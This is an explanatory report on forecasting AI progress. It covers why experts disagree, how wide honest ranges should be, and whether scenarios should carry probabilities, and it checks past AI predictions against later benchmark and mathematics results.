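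Disagreement among experts justifies a wide range if we can't tell who is more likely to be right. If some had a better record on similar questions, we could give their forecasts more weight, and the range might narrow.

### What the disputes are about

Sarma and colleagues trace the disagreement about AGI to three main disputes.

| Dispute | Competing views | Evidence that would help settle it |
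|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scaling up current designs will lead to AGI, or AGI will need fundamentally new ones | Whether models from training runs of $10 billion or more can handle truly unfamiliar problems |
| Diffusion | Very capable AI will help overcome barriers to its own adoption, or regulation, reorganization and public opposition will slow it down | Possibly nothing until much more capable systems exist, because current data fit both views |
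| Takeoff | After reaching human level, AI will improve dramatically within months, over several years, or only after a decade or more | How much AI research companies have automated, and whether progress speeds up as a result |

Only the disputes about capability and takeoff should widen the range of capability tiers, since the dispute about diffusion concerns adoption. The capability dispute mostly separates the low case from the middle one, and the takeoff dispute separates the middle from the high.

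The evidence on takeoff is easy to misread. Sarma and colleagues warn that greater automation of research doesn't by itself show that acceleration is coming, because companies might automate more and more just to maintain their current pace as ideas get harder to find. The best data, such as records of who or what wrote the code, belong to the companies.

More facts about today's systems may not resolve these disputes. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI risk from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about current facts. On existential risk, they mainly disagreed about causes and forecasts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, agreed about the current state of the technology but disagreed about how fast it would become more capable and whether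 people could recover from failures.

Koçak and colleagues studied podcast guests talking about risk, so their results may not apply to forecasts of capability. If the results do apply, another high benchmark score will narrow the range of forecasts less than an experiment that tests a disputed causal claim, such as that a larger budget lets AI agents find more efficiency gains.

### When the model itself may be wrong

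A forecaster who builds a mathematical model can calculate a range by varying its inputs. That range doesn't account for the possibility that the model describes AI progress badly. In Tadepalli's simulations, for instance, knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, but only if his model is right.

The median date for very capable AI varies widely across the models that Grace and colleagues list. It is 2052 in a model that compares AI with the brain's computing power, 2064 in one based on simulating a whole brain, after 2100 in two others, and after 3000 in one based on research insights. Some of these models predict AGI and others transformative AI, so differing definitions explain part of the spread, but probably not a gap of a thousand years.

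A forecaster who doubts a model has to place less confidence in its interval. Suppose a model gives 2028 to 2036 as its 90% interval for some milestone, and the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the model is roughly right. The model contributes 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, to the chance of a date in those years. If the forecaster's other models put half their probability in the same years, they add 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. The total is 78%, so the forecaster's own 90% interval has to be wider than 2028 to 2036.

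This kind of doubt is legitimate, but it can justify almost any range if a forecaster never says what might be wrong. A vague feeling that all models are unreliable gives no reason to extend the range to 2060 rather than 3000. A specific doubt is a reason to think one case more likely. For example, time horizons might stop tracking useful work, which would make the low case more likely, or AI might learn to choose research directions better than people do, which would make the high case more likely.

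Forecasters can also reduce the doubt by testing models on nearer events. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has systematically stress-tested or independently replicated the influential compute-based models. The best-known of these, which Cotra published in 2020, gave a median date of around 2050. Later analyses that put newer trends into such models gave central dates around 2030. A shift of that size after a few years of data suggests that the original inputs should have had wider ranges.

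### Why an honest range may need to be wider

Psychologists have found that the ranges people give are usually too narrow. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2008), Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Ilan Yaniv report that ranges people are 90% sure of typically contain the right answer only about half the time.

They then tested whether expertise helps. Information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, gave ranges for facts about the technology industry and about the university, so each group was expert on one subject. The experts' ranges were centered closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they missed about as often as the novices' ranges.

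If 90% intervals contain the outcome only half the time, they need to be about 2.4 times as wide, assuming a normal distribution. Suppose a forecaster's 90% interval for the end of 2030 runs from 3,500 to 340,000 hours, the results of the two steady trends. That range spans 6.6 doublings. Making it 2.4 times as wide gives about 16 doublings and moves the lower end to roughly 130 hours, only five times the level of November 2026, so a forecaster who had dismissed anything close to a stall would have to reconsider it.

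The upper end would rise to about 9 million hours, which is too large to be meaningful. The correction is also rough, because the experiments tested estimates of facts that someone could look up, rather than forecasts about a technology. Still, the experiments give no reason to think that expertise in AI keeps a forecaster from giving too narrow a range.

Part of the reason may be that people dislike wide ranges. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Dean Foster found that people often preferred a narrow estimate that just missed the right answer to a wide one that contained it, because they wanted an estimate to be informative as well as correct. An adviser who gives a minister an honest range may therefore seem less competent than one who confidently names a year.

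### Can a range this wide be wrong?

Critics of wide ranges can reply that a forecast covering every outcome is useless. If the cases run from no progress to 170 years of work, almost any result in 2030 will match one of them, and the forecaster can claim to have foreseen it.

This is a fair objection to cases that describe only a distant end point. It is weaker if each case names dated signs that people can observe along the way, and if the forecaster agrees in advance to drop any case the signs contradict. On the table's assumptions, a measured horizon of about 300 hours at the end of 2027 would be strong evidence against both a halt and a steady seven-month doubling time. It would not distinguish the fastest trend from the slowing one, because their predictions of 330 and 190 hours differ by less than a factor of two, and METR's estimates can be off by more than that.

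Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers of this kind. If AI systems can complete several-week software projects without human help, planners should revise the assumptions behind slower scenarios. The low case needs equally clear signs. Someone who expects a stall could predict, for example, that horizons will grow by less than 50% in a year, or that success on open-ended research won't improve when scores on checkable tasks do.

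But if AI automates research within a year or two, as in the high case, governments may have to act before the signs are clear. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare for several cases at once.

Another way to discourage uninformative ranges is to penalize width. Statisticians can score a 90% interval by adding its width to 20 times the distance by which it misses the outcome, and lower scores are better. If width and distance are measured in doublings, the range from 27 to 340,000 hours scores 13.6 for any outcome inside it. An interval from 2,000 to 50,000 hours scores 4.6 if it contains the outcome, but 24.6 if the outcome is 1,000 hours, one doubling too low. The wide range carries less risk of a large penalty, but it scores worse than any narrower range that contains the outcome.

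### Who benefits from each case?

Forecasters and the people who quote them often benefit when others believe a particular case. AI laboratories need large investments, which are easier to raise if investors believe the high case. In Murphy and colleagues' summary, the laboratories' leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while most of the panel expected slower progress. Investors who own shares in AI companies also gain when others expect fast progress, and those betting against the shares gain when others expect a stall.

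Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies spending the most on data centers often publish the boldest forecasts too, so the spending and the forecasts aren't independent evidence. Companies lose money if they are wrong, which may make their spending more credible than their words. But a company might invest heavily even while doubting that AGI is close, because letting a competitor get there first would be so damaging.

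Campaigners can benefit from either end of the range. A group calling for a pause gains support if superintelligence seems near, so it may emphasize the same high case as the laboratories it wants to stop. A group opposing regulation can use the low case to argue that new rules are premature. A public body may prefer a very wide range because it wants to avoid embarrassment whatever happens.

A forecast isn't wrong just because the forecaster has a stake in it. Industry employees on the panel gave much the same forecasts as other experts, which is some evidence that working in the industry doesn't determine what people predict. However, only about a quarter of those employees worked for the leading AI companies, so the comparison is a weak test of how those companies' interests affect forecasts.

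Interests matter most when outsiders can't check the inputs. For example, the coding uplift that Anthropic's own employees estimate leads to a much earlier date for fully automated coding than METR's estimate does.

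## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

The OECD, the UK Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations published AI scenarios without saying how likely each one was. Many forecasters think those probabilities are what a reader most needs to know. Planners, who use scenarios to test decisions, reply that nobody knows the probabilities and that a good plan shouldn't depend on them.

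### The planners' case

An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down next year, but can use records of past fires to estimate how many will. The Government Office for Science contrasts this kind of risk with deep uncertainty, where people don't know the outcomes or even the range of possibilities. There are no past cases of AI taking over AI research, so a 30% chance of that happening would look like the insurer's estimate without having the same support.

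The Government Office for Science therefore suggests that departments take each scenario as given and ask what it would mean for their area. They can then look for where a policy fails and for policies that work tolerably well in every scenario. The Office also wants all departments to use the same five scenarios, so that they don't make long-term plans for incompatible futures.

A planner can compare policies in this way without probabilities. Suppose a ministry has three options for retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI. The table gives the total cost of each option in billions of dollars, including the harm from being unprepared.

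| Option | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Start a small program that can expand | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Start a large program now | 6 | 5 | 8 |

In the high case, waiting costs 12 billion more than the best option, and in the low case, the large program costs 6 billion more. The small program is never more than 2 billion worse than the best option, so a planner who wants to limit the largest possible regret would choose it.

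The small program is also the cheapest on average under a wide range of beliefs. Waiting would cost less than the small program if the ministry gave the high case a 5% chance and the middle case 40%, and the large program would cost less if those chances were 60% and 30%. Officials whose beliefs fall well between these two examples don't have to settle on exact probabilities.

Sarma and colleagues similarly advise planners to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than plan around a single date. Defense planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan or an attack like September 11 without first agreeing on how likely it is. These planners choose scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal and would be hard to handle.

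A probability may also be of little use in choosing a policy. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. The official would learn more from a conditional forecast, such as how the expected date of AGI would change if governments restricted exports of AI chips.

A forecast of AI progress can also affect the outcome, whereas the insurer's forecast of fires doesn't change how many houses burn. Gordon Moore observed that his law about chips became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies believed they would fall behind if they didn't keep to it. Similarly, a confident prediction of fast AI progress may attract investment that speeds it up, or alarm governments into slowing it down.

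### Acting too early or too late

People often argue that governments should plan for early AGI because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues describe both outcomes. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments will only have paid early for technical staff and testing facilities they could use anyway.

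Money spent on speculative dangers can't go to present ones. Premature rules may favor large companies that can afford to comply and hold back defensive uses of AI. These downsides are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the research that never happened.

Sarma and colleagues also warn that unequal costs can justify almost any precaution. A short calculation shows why. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it pays for itself on average when

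p > C / L

where p is the chance that the loss would otherwise happen. If the loss is a thousand times the cost, any chance above 0.1% is enough. A planner who imagines a large enough catastrophe can defend any expense, and can reject one only by judging that p is below the threshold. The argument from unequal costs therefore reduces the need for precise probabilities but doesn't remove the need for rough ones.

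Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that are useful in every case, such as building the expertise to test AI systems. The case for other measures depends on when AGI arrives. Officials who adopt strict safety rules in the near term are assuming that AGI is close, and those who take a wait-and-see approach to jobs are assuming that it isn't, so both are already relying on a view of what is likely.

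### The forecasters' case

Forecasters worry that if scenarios come without probabilities, readers will supply their own. Readers may assume that the middle case is what the author expects and that the low and high cases are equally unlikely, though the superforecasters surveyed by Karger and colleagues considered the slow case the most likely of the three.

Words such as "plausible" don't solve the problem, because people understand them differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

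Planners also judge likelihood when they decide which scenarios to include. Suppose the ministry adds a fourth case, in which waiting costs 60 billion dollars, the small program 40 billion and the large program 15 billion. The small program would cost 25 billion more than the best option in that case, so the planner would switch to the large program. Whether the fourth case belongs in the table depends on how likely it is.

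Detail creates another difficulty, because a more detailed prediction can seem more likely even though it has more ways to be wrong. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in a 1983 paper. Their subjects included 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the chance that this would happen and Russia would also invade Poland. The second group gave higher estimates.

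The invasion and the suspension of relations together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, since the countries might suspend relations for some other reason. But the average estimate, a geometric mean, was 0.47% for both events together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave people a reason to expect the suspension. Students made the same mistake about a hypothetical flood in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. They gave such a flood a 2.2% chance, but gave a 3.1% chance to an earthquake in California causing one.

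Each person in these experiments saw only one version and chose from nine fixed answers, so the results show the direction of the error better than its size. People can make the error even when they see both versions. When Tversky and Kahneman let students bet real money on sequences of die rolls, 65% chose a longer sequence over a shorter one it contained, even though the longer one was less likely to appear.

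A reader of *AI 2027* may find superintelligence by the end of 2027 more likely after reading about the spies and committee votes that come before it. Scenario writers are vulnerable too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists broke possible futures for Canada and Japan into increasingly specific stories. As they added detail, they gave each future a higher probability, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The open-minded experts, who had the best forecasting records, were the most susceptible to this effect.

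Although this error might lead planners to distrust anyone's probabilities, Tetlock could detect it only because the experts had written numbers down. Requiring the probabilities to add up to 100% also limits the error. Had the experts written the same stories without numbers, they might have become just as overconfident without anyone noticing.

### The climate scenario that became "business as usual"

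Climate scientists have argued about this for decades. In 2001, the climatologist Stephen Schneider urged the researchers who wrote the United Nations climate panel's emissions scenarios to say how likely each one was, because users would otherwise guess. Two of them, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, replied that emissions depend on human choices, to which nobody can assign scientific probabilities.

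The next generation of scenarios also came without probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the extra heating it assumes for 2100, 8.5 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface. Its developers based it on the upper end of published scenarios without climate policy. Many researchers and journalists nevertheless called it "business as usual", as if it described what would happen unless governments acted.

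Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized this reading in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020). They pointed out that RCP8.5 would require coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, which exceeds some estimates of recoverable coal. The scenario leads to almost 5°C of warming by 2100, whereas they expected about 3°C under the policies of the time.

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the scenario in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They found that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of its projection, and argued that it was still useful for studying risks up to mid-century. But a good match over 15 years is weak evidence about coal use in 2090, so each side could be right about the period it was concerned with.

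Whether to use RCP8.5, the highest scenario, depends on the decision. An engineer can reasonably use it to test whether a dam would survive extreme conditions, but an economist who uses it to estimate the expected damage from climate change will probably get too high a figure.

Readers could easily make the same mistake with AI. The Government Office for Science leaves new British policies out of its scenarios, including "Slow Burn", but a reader could take this to mean that "Take-Off" is what will happen if the government does nothing.

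### Turning three cases into a distribution

A forecaster who is willing to use probabilities can build the cases around percentiles from the start. The low case is then the 10th percentile, with a 10% chance of a lower result. The middle case is the 50th percentile, or median, and the high case is the 90th, with a 10% chance of a higher result. A common shortcut from the oil industry, Swanson's rule, estimates the average outcome as

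mean ≈ 0.3 × P10 + 0.4 × P50 + 0.3 × P90

The outer cases get 30% each, even though only 10% of outcomes lie beyond each one, because they also represent many of the outcomes between them and the median. In a normal distribution, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 1.28 standard deviations from the median, so the three weighted cases have 0.6 × 1.28², or 98%, of the distribution's variance. Weights of 10%, 80% and 10% would give only 33% and greatly understate the forecaster's uncertainty.

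Suppose a forecaster applies this to AI time horizons, starting from the 27 hours that METR reported in November 2026.

| Case | Percentile | Doublings by the end of 2030 | Time horizon | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10th | 5 | 860 hours | 30% |
| Middle | 50th | 8 | 6,900 hours | 40% |
| High | 90th | 15 | 880,000 hours | 30% |

The average is 1.5 + 3.2 + 4.5 = 9.2 doublings, which would bring the horizon to about 16,000 hours. Averaging the hours directly gives about 270,000, almost all of it from the high case. Both calculations are valid, but a forecaster has to say which one they used. Averaging doublings is usually better when outcomes differ by factors of a thousand.

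The weights only make sense for cases built at these percentiles. Hobbs and colleagues didn't place "slows", "continues" and "accelerates" at any percentile, so someone who gave them 30%, 40% and 30% would be inventing probabilities.

The method can also mislead when outcomes fall into two groups, as they might if AI research either becomes self-sustaining or doesn't. Suppose the forecaster sees a 45% chance of self-sustaining acceleration, with about 14 doublings, and a 55% chance of no such acceleration, with about 6. If each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, the three percentiles are again about 5, 8 and 15.

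The table would look the same, but its average of 9.2 doublings would now fall between the two groups, and the forecaster would put the chance of ending up with between 9 and 11 doublings at only about 2%. An agency that prepared for the average would be preparing for a future that the forecaster considers very unlikely.

The median also becomes unstable. If the chance of self-sustaining acceleration rises from 45% to 55%, the median jumps from 8 doublings to 12, or from 6,900 hours to 110,000. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that chances of 20% and 50% for an intelligence explosion weren't hugely different. In this example, two forecasters with those chances would publish medians of 6.5 and 10 doublings, an 11-fold difference in horizon. A forecaster who expects such a split should give a separate probability and range for each group.

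### The panel question that wasn't about probability

The best-known attempt to assign probabilities to AI scenarios had a problem with the wording of its question. Murphy and colleagues asked members of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the state of AI. When the institute announced the first results in 2025, it reported the answers as the chances of the scenarios themselves, with the average expert giving rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%.

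Critics pointed out that these are different quantities. Suppose a panelist sees a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the panelist expects 80% of colleagues to recognize it. If it doesn't, one in six will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share is then

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 16.7% = 23%

The published figure could therefore come from someone who gives rapid progress only a 10% chance, or from someone who is certain that progress will be moderate and expects 23% of the panel to disagree. We can't tell what the panelists believed, and some may have misunderstood the question. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

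One critic objected to the scenarios themselves, putting the chance of even the slow scenario's capabilities by 2030 at well under one in a thousand. The critic thought that calling them "slow" progress pushed respondents toward high expectations. One of the report's authors replied that some participants believed AI had already reached the slow scenario. Progress since then has supported their view, at least in software.

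The institute corrected its wording, so the 23% now refers to the share of panelists, but its researchers defended the question's design. They said that the panel's vote in 2030 will let them score the forecasts, and that asking about the panel separates a forecaster's own stubborn opinion from what other experts are likely to conclude. They added that "best match" covers outcomes below the slow scenario or above the rapid one, and that their main findings didn't depend on this question.

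The need to score forecasts is a good reason to ask about the panel's verdict, but it doesn't require asking for a share of the votes. Karger and colleagues found a better wording for their own survey, which asked for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. The panelist in the example would then answer 10%, because "rapid" would win the vote only if progress was rapid.

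That wording still combines uncertainty about AI with uncertainty about the experts' judgment. Karger and colleagues told respondents to consider both and showed them the earlier panel's average answers (29.8% slow, 47.9% moderate and 22.3% rapid, by a preliminary count), which may have influenced the new forecasts.

In February 2026, the researchers gave a shorter version of the survey to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The table compares the median answers, which don't have to add up to 100%.

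| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, main survey | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Experts, panel | 24% | 50% | 20% |
| Superforecasters, main survey | 41% | 46% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, panel | 26% | 54% | 15% |

The panel had a much smaller proportion of economists, but that can't explain the whole difference, since the median economist also gave the rapid case a higher probability on the panel (20%) than in the main survey (10%). Timing may have contributed, since the panel answered in February and early March, whereas the main survey had been running since October.

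The medians also hide a lot of disagreement. A quarter of the AI specialists in the main survey gave the slow case a probability of 16.5% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

### What the 2026 update adds

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published the panel's forecasts for the date of AGI. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median member of each group gave that condition an 80% chance.

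The survey's definition compares AI with a 90th-percentile professional in each mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote in the same update sets a higher bar, describing AGI as surpassing "the top human performance" on most non-physical work.

Without the condition, the median expert's answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 50% chance only by the late 2050s, several years after the headline date.

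These answers fit badly with the panel's forecast for the rapid scenario, in which AI systems can surpass the best human minds and workers by the end of 2030. The median expert gave this scenario a 20% chance in February, but in the spring gave AGI about the same chance by 2039. Some of the gap may arise because the rapid scenario could be the best match for what happens without coming true in every detail, while AGI has to meet a standard in every office occupation. Even so, the two results suggest that the panel's probabilities depend heavily on how the question describes the future.

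The panel's members may also be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks.

### Weights attached to policies

*Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), a guide for European decision-makers by the German nonprofit appliedAI Institute, ties probabilities directly to policies. In August 2026 it gave a 5% chance to a plateau in AI capability over the next 36 months, 50% to continued progress and 45% to accelerated progress. It treats these three scenarios as covering every possibility, so the probabilities add up to 100%.

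The appliedAI Institute then sorts 33 proposed measures by the cases in which they would be worthwhile. It labels 20 of them "no regret", including AI literacy and faster public procurement. It labels another eight "Conditional (95%)", where 95% is the combined chance of continued and accelerated progress. The remaining five, such as emergency taxes in case labor income falls quickly, apply only to the accelerated case and are labeled 45%.

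This list combines the planners' search for robust policies with the forecasters' probabilities. A government can't decide how much to spend from the labels alone, because a measure with a 45% chance of being useful may be worth more than one with a 95% chance if it prevents a much larger loss. The appliedAI Institute instead orders its measures by urgency, and puts rapid intervention against sudden jumps in capability ahead of ten no-regret measures.

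The weights are harder to defend. The appliedAI Institute presents them as its own assessment. The expert opinion it cites on the accelerated case comes from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who have all run technology companies and may benefit from high expectations of AI.

The 45% would also be hard to score. In the accelerated case, sudden advances in AI autonomy and in the automation of research "become plausible" within 36 months, and people in 2029 could disagree about whether that had happened. This case is also less demanding than the panel's rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses the best workers. The gap between 45% and 20% may therefore come from the definitions, and averaging the two numbers would be a mistake.

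### Joining the two methods

J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a way to combine scenarios and forecasts in *A Better Crystal Ball*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020. Planners first write several contrasting scenarios. They then look for near-term events that would be more likely on the way to one scenario than another, and ask forecasters to estimate the probability of each. The scenarios keep planners from overlooking a possibility, and the short-term questions produce forecasts that can be scored.

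Suppose a government gives the low case 30%, the middle case 50% and the high case 20%. The sign it chooses is that AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help by the end of 2027. The table shows how the sign would change its probabilities.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the case today | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of the sign in this case | 5% | 30% | 80% |
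| Chance of the case if the sign appears | 5% | 46% | 49% |
| Chance of the case if it doesn't | 42% | 52% | 6% |

The sign is informative because its probability differs so much between the cases. A sign that is equally likely in all three, such as the release of another chatbot, would leave the first row unchanged. A single sign can also appear for unrelated reasons, so Scoblic and Tetlock recommend using clusters of questions.

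The government can revise its probabilities before the sign appears. The figures in the table imply a 33% chance that it will appear. If forecasters later raise that to 60%, the chance of the high case rises from 20% to 32%. But the figures in the second row are also judgments, and a planner who gets them wrong will update confidently in the wrong direction.

Sarma and colleagues recommend similar signs as triggers for revising assumptions, and they also want governments to combine scenario planning with forecasts. But they caution against "trip wires" that would set off a fixed response. AI has passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could foresee.

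A government can keep a promise to reassess more easily than a promise to act, but it can then reassess indefinitely and do nothing. Leading AI companies go further in their safety frameworks by committing to stronger protections once a model has certain dangerous capabilities. Such commitments are more practical when the response is narrow and one organization controls it.

The right trigger for action also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to respond to pre-release tests and to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They think support for research should continue whatever the forecasts say. Help for workers can wait until jobs and wages change, but governments may need years to pass the laws and set up the programs.

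A trigger is therefore useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. If a program takes two years to set up and the trigger occurs one year before people need it, a government that waits for the trigger will be a year late. To be ready on time, it would have to start when forecasters raise their estimate of the trigger's probability, and accept that it will sometimes pay for a program that nobody ends up needing.

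## How past predictions of AI progress turned out

The best-known early predictions about AI overestimated how fast it would progress. Since 2021, forecasters have more often underestimated progress, especially on math and other tasks with checkable answers.

### Predictions that came too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He was also too optimistic about chess. In 1957 he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would beat the world champion within ten years, but it took forty.

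Simon and Newell had some evidence for their predictions, since their program Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work of formal logic. But this was weak evidence of how well AI would do at other human work, because logic has exact rules and a proof is either valid or not. Forecasters still disagree about how well success on checkable tasks predicts success on open-ended ones.

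In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

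AI became useful for reading many kinds of scan. But radiologists also perform procedures and advise other doctors, and hospitals may order more scans when each one takes less time to read. Hinton's advice depended on hospitals needing fewer radiologists soon after AI became able to read scans.

Leaders of AI companies have missed deadlines too. By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions and marked four as misses. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its sample probably overstates how often these leaders are wrong.

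Under a strict deadline, a prediction that comes true late also counts the same as one that never comes true. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compared many forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He concluded that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Readers who had allowed six to 18 months for what the leaders expected in six months would have done well.

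In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away.

A date twenty years away is close enough to interest readers and far enough off that nobody can soon prove the author wrong. If forecasters choose that distance regardless of the state of the technology, the predicted date moves back as time passes and contains little information. Armstrong and Sotala also found that the experts' predictions closely resembled earlier predictions that had failed.

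Armstrong and Sotala's data don't show that all these predictions were wrong. A 2012 prediction that human-level AI was twenty years away could still come true in 2032. The predictions also weren't a random sample, since people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it. Some were vague, and Armstrong and Sotala had to turn them into a single year. More recently, the dates AI researchers predict have stopped moving later. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, the predicted date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier.

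### Benchmarks that forecasters underestimated

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for forecasts of AI benchmark scores. One was for MATH, a set of high-school competition problems on which the best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. Google's model Minerva scored 50.3% on the last day of June 2022, nearly reaching the 2025 forecast three years early.

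Steinhardt wrote afterwards that even these forecasters had expected faster progress than he had. They underestimated some of AI's progress, but overestimated it on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading changes to a picture.

Part of the error may come from how people extrapolate from low scores. Todd admits to overlooking that a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. Suppose a score has just doubled from 3.5% to 7%. A forecaster who adds another 3.5 points predicts 10.5% next, while one who expects another doubling predicts 14%. After three more periods, the two forecasts are 21% and 112%. A score can't exceed 100%, so a forecaster also has to judge when growth will slow.

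A larger study began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chances they assigned to four AI results that later occurred. These included scores on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages.

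| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvements in language models raised scores on all four tests, so it is fairer to say that the superforecasters made one large mistake, about how fast language models would improve, than four separate ones. Their figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would happen only if the results were independent.

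The same forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median domain expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The forecasters therefore didn't underestimate technology in general, and a rule such as "assume that everything will happen sooner" would have made their climate forecasts worse.

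Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the existing trend. This result may overstate how well trend extrapolation works for AI, because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-changing quantities.

Forecasters were still underestimating AI on some tests in 2025. Todd, who joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel that August, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026.

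Todd blames much of this on not knowing which trend to extrapolate, a problem for anyone building a middle case. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the slower and faster trends, and progress stayed on the faster one.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven such problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (Murphy et al., 2025) reports median forecasts from 277 experts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. It lists the 2040 forecast among the panel's headline findings.

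A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and its partners were close to solving one of the Millennium problems. Pessimists replied that gifted students can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, but a Millennium problem might require new concepts. Some thought current language models could never produce such concepts.

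About a year later, on September 8, 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents under their direction had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem. The agents had found a singularity, a case in which the equations for fluid flow break down, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

The Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. It concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge wrote on his website that he had discovered a proof "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every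 step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

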